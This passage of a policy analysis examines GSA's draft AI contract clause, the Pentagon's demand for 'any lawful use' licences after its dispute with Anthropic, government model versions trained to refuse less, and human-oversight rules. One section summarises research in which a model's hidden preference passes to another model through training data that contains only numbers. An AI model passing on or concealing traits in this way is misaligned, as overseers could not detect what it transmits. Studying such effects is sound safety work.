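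| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Forbidden | No rule against them | No reported change from June |
| Conflict between the clause and the vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails, even over terms of service and click-through agreements |
| Political bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | A duty to "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
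| Changes that weaken a model's guardrails | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |

The changes to permitted uses matter most for the norm. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* reports that in June GSA described its licence as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract. Will's list of changes since June does not include the licence, which suggests that this limit survived.

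Suppose a housing agency buys a chatbot to summarise applications for help with rent, and the vendor's terms forbid using it to track individuals. Under the March draft, the agency could later have used the chatbot to search applicants' social media posts, if this was lawful, because the clause would have overridden the vendor's ban. Under the June draft, the agency would have had a licence only to summarise applications. It would have needed a new agreement for the searches, which the vendor could have refused.

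GSA kept the precedence rule in all three versions, but the rule had less effect as the licence narrowed. It determines which text applies when the clause and the vendor's terms conflict. In March, almost any limit on lawful use would have conflicted with the clause, but from June a vendor could ban an unrelated use without creating a conflict. The rule still matters if a vendor agrees to a job in the contract and then forbids part of it in its online terms.

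The June licence also covered only commercially available features, unless the contract specified otherwise. An agency would normally get the same model as other customers, including its usual refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) counts the narrower licence among the main protections for contractors.

Even the March draft was less absolute than the Pentagon's demand. GSA would have let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the licence for a particular order. It also said that the rule against refusals did not require a vendor to retrain its model. A vendor would have had to remove a filter that enforced company policy, but could apparently have kept any refusals the model had learned in training.

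### Why the term did not survive

GSA's clause affected many more kinds of seller than the Pentagon's dispute with one developer. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a larger company's model, under a standard agreement that the smaller company cannot negotiate. The March draft would have required the smaller company to promise that its supplier complied with the clause, although the supplier had never agreed to comply.

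GSA also asked the public for comments and acted on them. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that by August the complaints from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the rules on bias. Hegseth, by contrast, could impose his term by an order to his own department, and he had a direct use for it. A civilian agency that buys a chatbot for office work gives up little if the licence covers only office work.

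The March wording lasted just over three months. This fits the pattern in the histories of GPS and encryption, because GSA only had to rewrite a draft to drop the term.

If the wording had survived, it might have applied beyond federal offices. In March, GSA defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through the agency under two sections of federal law. One of those sections lets state and local governments, including school districts, buy software from the Schedule. A police force could therefore have received a model on terms like the Pentagon's without asking for them.

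### Did GSA copy the Pentagon?

The order of events is consistent with GSA copying the defence term. Hegseth issued his instruction in January, and GSA dated its draft February 2026 and released it in March. The wording is also similar, with "any lawful use" in Hegseth's instruction and "any lawful Government purpose" in GSA's draft. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the draft as following the government's public break with Anthropic.

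GSA cited the White House budget office, civilian standards and an executive order on AI, but no Pentagon document. It took its definition of an AI system from a law that mainly concerns civilian agencies, although Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill for 2023. Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the defence bill because the bill nearly always passes.

The Pentagon and GSA may instead have been following the same political leaders. Trump tried to ban Anthropic from the whole government, so the White House was involved in both defence and civilian purchasing. If the White House wanted the same licence everywhere, GSA could have adopted it without the Pentagon's influence.

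GSA would probably have written an AI clause even without the dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that met his administration's principles on political bias, and in December the budget office told agencies to revise their purchasing policies. The order explains the rules on bias but not the demand for a licence covering every lawful purpose. Since GSA had spent a decade moving towards vendors' terms, the dispute is the most likely reason for the sudden change. This evidence is circumstantial, and a record of how GSA drafted the licence would be much stronger evidence.

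The civilian order had a more lasting effect on the final text than the military one. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could use this phrase to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter final version left less room for political misuse.

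The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic did not spread to the whole government either. Anthropic extended its GSA deal, which offered Claude to federal agencies at $1 per user, until the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October, a month after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, GSA expanded the agreement with a 40 per cent discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would hardly affect most civilian agencies, though a ban on mass surveillance could matter to the FBI.

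GSA's clause shows a small sign of reaching private business. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) suggests that companies borrow its rules on notice of model changes, access to the replacement and testing by the buyer. GSA's March draft asked for 30 days to evaluate a major new version before the old one was withdrawn. Zava's post is one blogger's advice and doesn't show that companies have adopted these terms. But private buyers will copy terms that solve their own problems, and most would like warning before a model changes, though few need a licence for every lawful government purpose.

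GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that it can rescind. A formal rulemaking with another round of comments will follow. The wording could become harder to remove once it is in thousands of contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November, and contracting officers may insert it into existing contracts.

### Separate versions for government

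Contract terms can stay in one sector more easily if the product is different there. A company can make a government version of a model in a few steps:

1. It takes a copy of its base model, the product of the first and most expensive stage of training.
2. It trains the copy further, for example to answer questions about weapons that the consumer version refuses.
3. It changes the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and adjusts the filters that check requests and answers.
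4. It runs the copy on separate computers, to which only government users have access.

The training in the second step changes only the copy, so consumers keep the original model with its usual refusals. Anthropic had done something similar before the dispute. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that it said "refuse less" when handling classified information. Anthropic was therefore willing to change a model's behaviour for military and intelligence users while still prohibiting two uses of it.

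The Pentagon seems to have wanted to take such changes further. In September 2026 The Intercept reported that documents about OpenAI's defence contract described a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denied that it had agreed to this. The documents are good evidence that somebody wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI built one. "Minimal" also has no fixed meaning. A model might refuse very little because it has stopped rejecting harmless questions that mention weapons, or because it will help with anything.

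The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals also suggests that civilian norms had shaped military AI first. OpenAI and its competitors had trained their models to refuse certain requests mainly with the public in mind, and the product the Pentagon bought came with those refusals.

GSA's March draft would have kept government versions of AI models separate from commercial ones. Vendors would have had to reserve any customised model for the government's exclusive use and store government data separately from other customers' data. They would also have been barred from using government data, including the model's answers, to train models for anyone else. GSA wrote these rules to protect the government's information, but they would also have made it harder for a model's behaviour in government use to carry over to the versions the public uses.

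A separate government version can still affect consumers if both versions share training. Suppose a base model refuses 6 per cent of questions about weapons, and its maker trains the government copy to refuse only 1 per cent. Consumers still get the 6 per cent rate. The next year, the company decides it is wasteful to train the base model to refuse and then undo that training for a large customer. It removes much of the refusal training from the new base model, which now refuses 2 per cent. Consumers will get the lower rate too, unless the company trains their version to refuse more. These numbers are invented, but companies do have this incentive because every extra version costs money to train and test.

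GSA's draft would not have stopped vendors from using what they learned on government projects in their consumer products. Vendors kept ownership of their base models, and the restrictions on customised work did not cover methods that a vendor had developed independently. A company could learn from a government project how to reduce refusals cheaply, develop its own version of the technique and use it in its next consumer model, without any government data leaving the government's computers.

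Training one model on another's answers is a less obvious way to pass on a tendency. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that did not fit the required format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the sequences contained only numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A government version and a consumer version from the same company may well share a base, so a company that trained one on the other's answers could pass on a tendency without noticing it in the data.

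This experiment does not show that military behaviour has reached any consumer chatbot. Researchers could test for this by giving each new consumer model the same set of borderline requests and recording its refusals. A drop in refusals soon after a large defence contract would be suggestive, but researchers would need to rule out other causes, since companies also reduce refusals because ordinary users find them annoying.

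### Human judgement over the use of force

The Pentagon had already limited its own conduct on AI through an older norm, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

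The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and the department has wide discretion over what counts as "appropriate". A commander who sends out a weapon to attack any radar in a set area for one hour may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the area and the time. Anthropic's contractual ban was therefore stricter than the department's own policy.

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for all its AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for what the AI does. "Governable" means that they must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If Sullivan is right that military incentives favour speed, principles like these need an unusually strong defender inside the department, because the officials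 who benefit from faster deployment can also rewrite them.

Civilian governments also have rules on human oversight, but most do not seem to come from the directive. GSA's March draft required vendors to provide a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". In practice, vendors had to provide records that summarised the steps the model took, explained which model handled a request, and linked to the sources used. GSA kept the requirement in June. It cited no defence document, and the wording is closest to a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which calls for "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" in high-impact uses. The word "traceability" recalls the 2020 principles, but engineers and auditors used it long before then.

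Executive Order 13960, an earlier document that Trump signed in December 2020, offers much better evidence of a link. It set out principles for AI in civilian agencies and cited the Pentagon's principles, then ten months old, as an example of what defence and intelligence agencies had already done. Some of the wording is also similar. The Pentagon wanted to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Civilian agencies were to keep mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate existing applications of AI" whose performance was inconsistent with their intended use. The dates, the citation and the shared verbs make it very likely that the civilian principle was drafted with the military one at hand.

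The order adopts the rule about deactivation, which transfers easily because an office that uses AI to sort benefit claims may need to switch it off. It omits Directive 3000.09's language about force, which has no obvious use in such an office.

The norm of human oversight has an older civilian history in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and stop them, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. This requirement resembles rules in earlier European laws on personal data. A French law of 1978 prohibited courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, and in 1995 the EU gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made only by computer. The French law came 34 years before Directive 3000.09, so the general idea that a person should make important decisions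 cannot have started with the directive.
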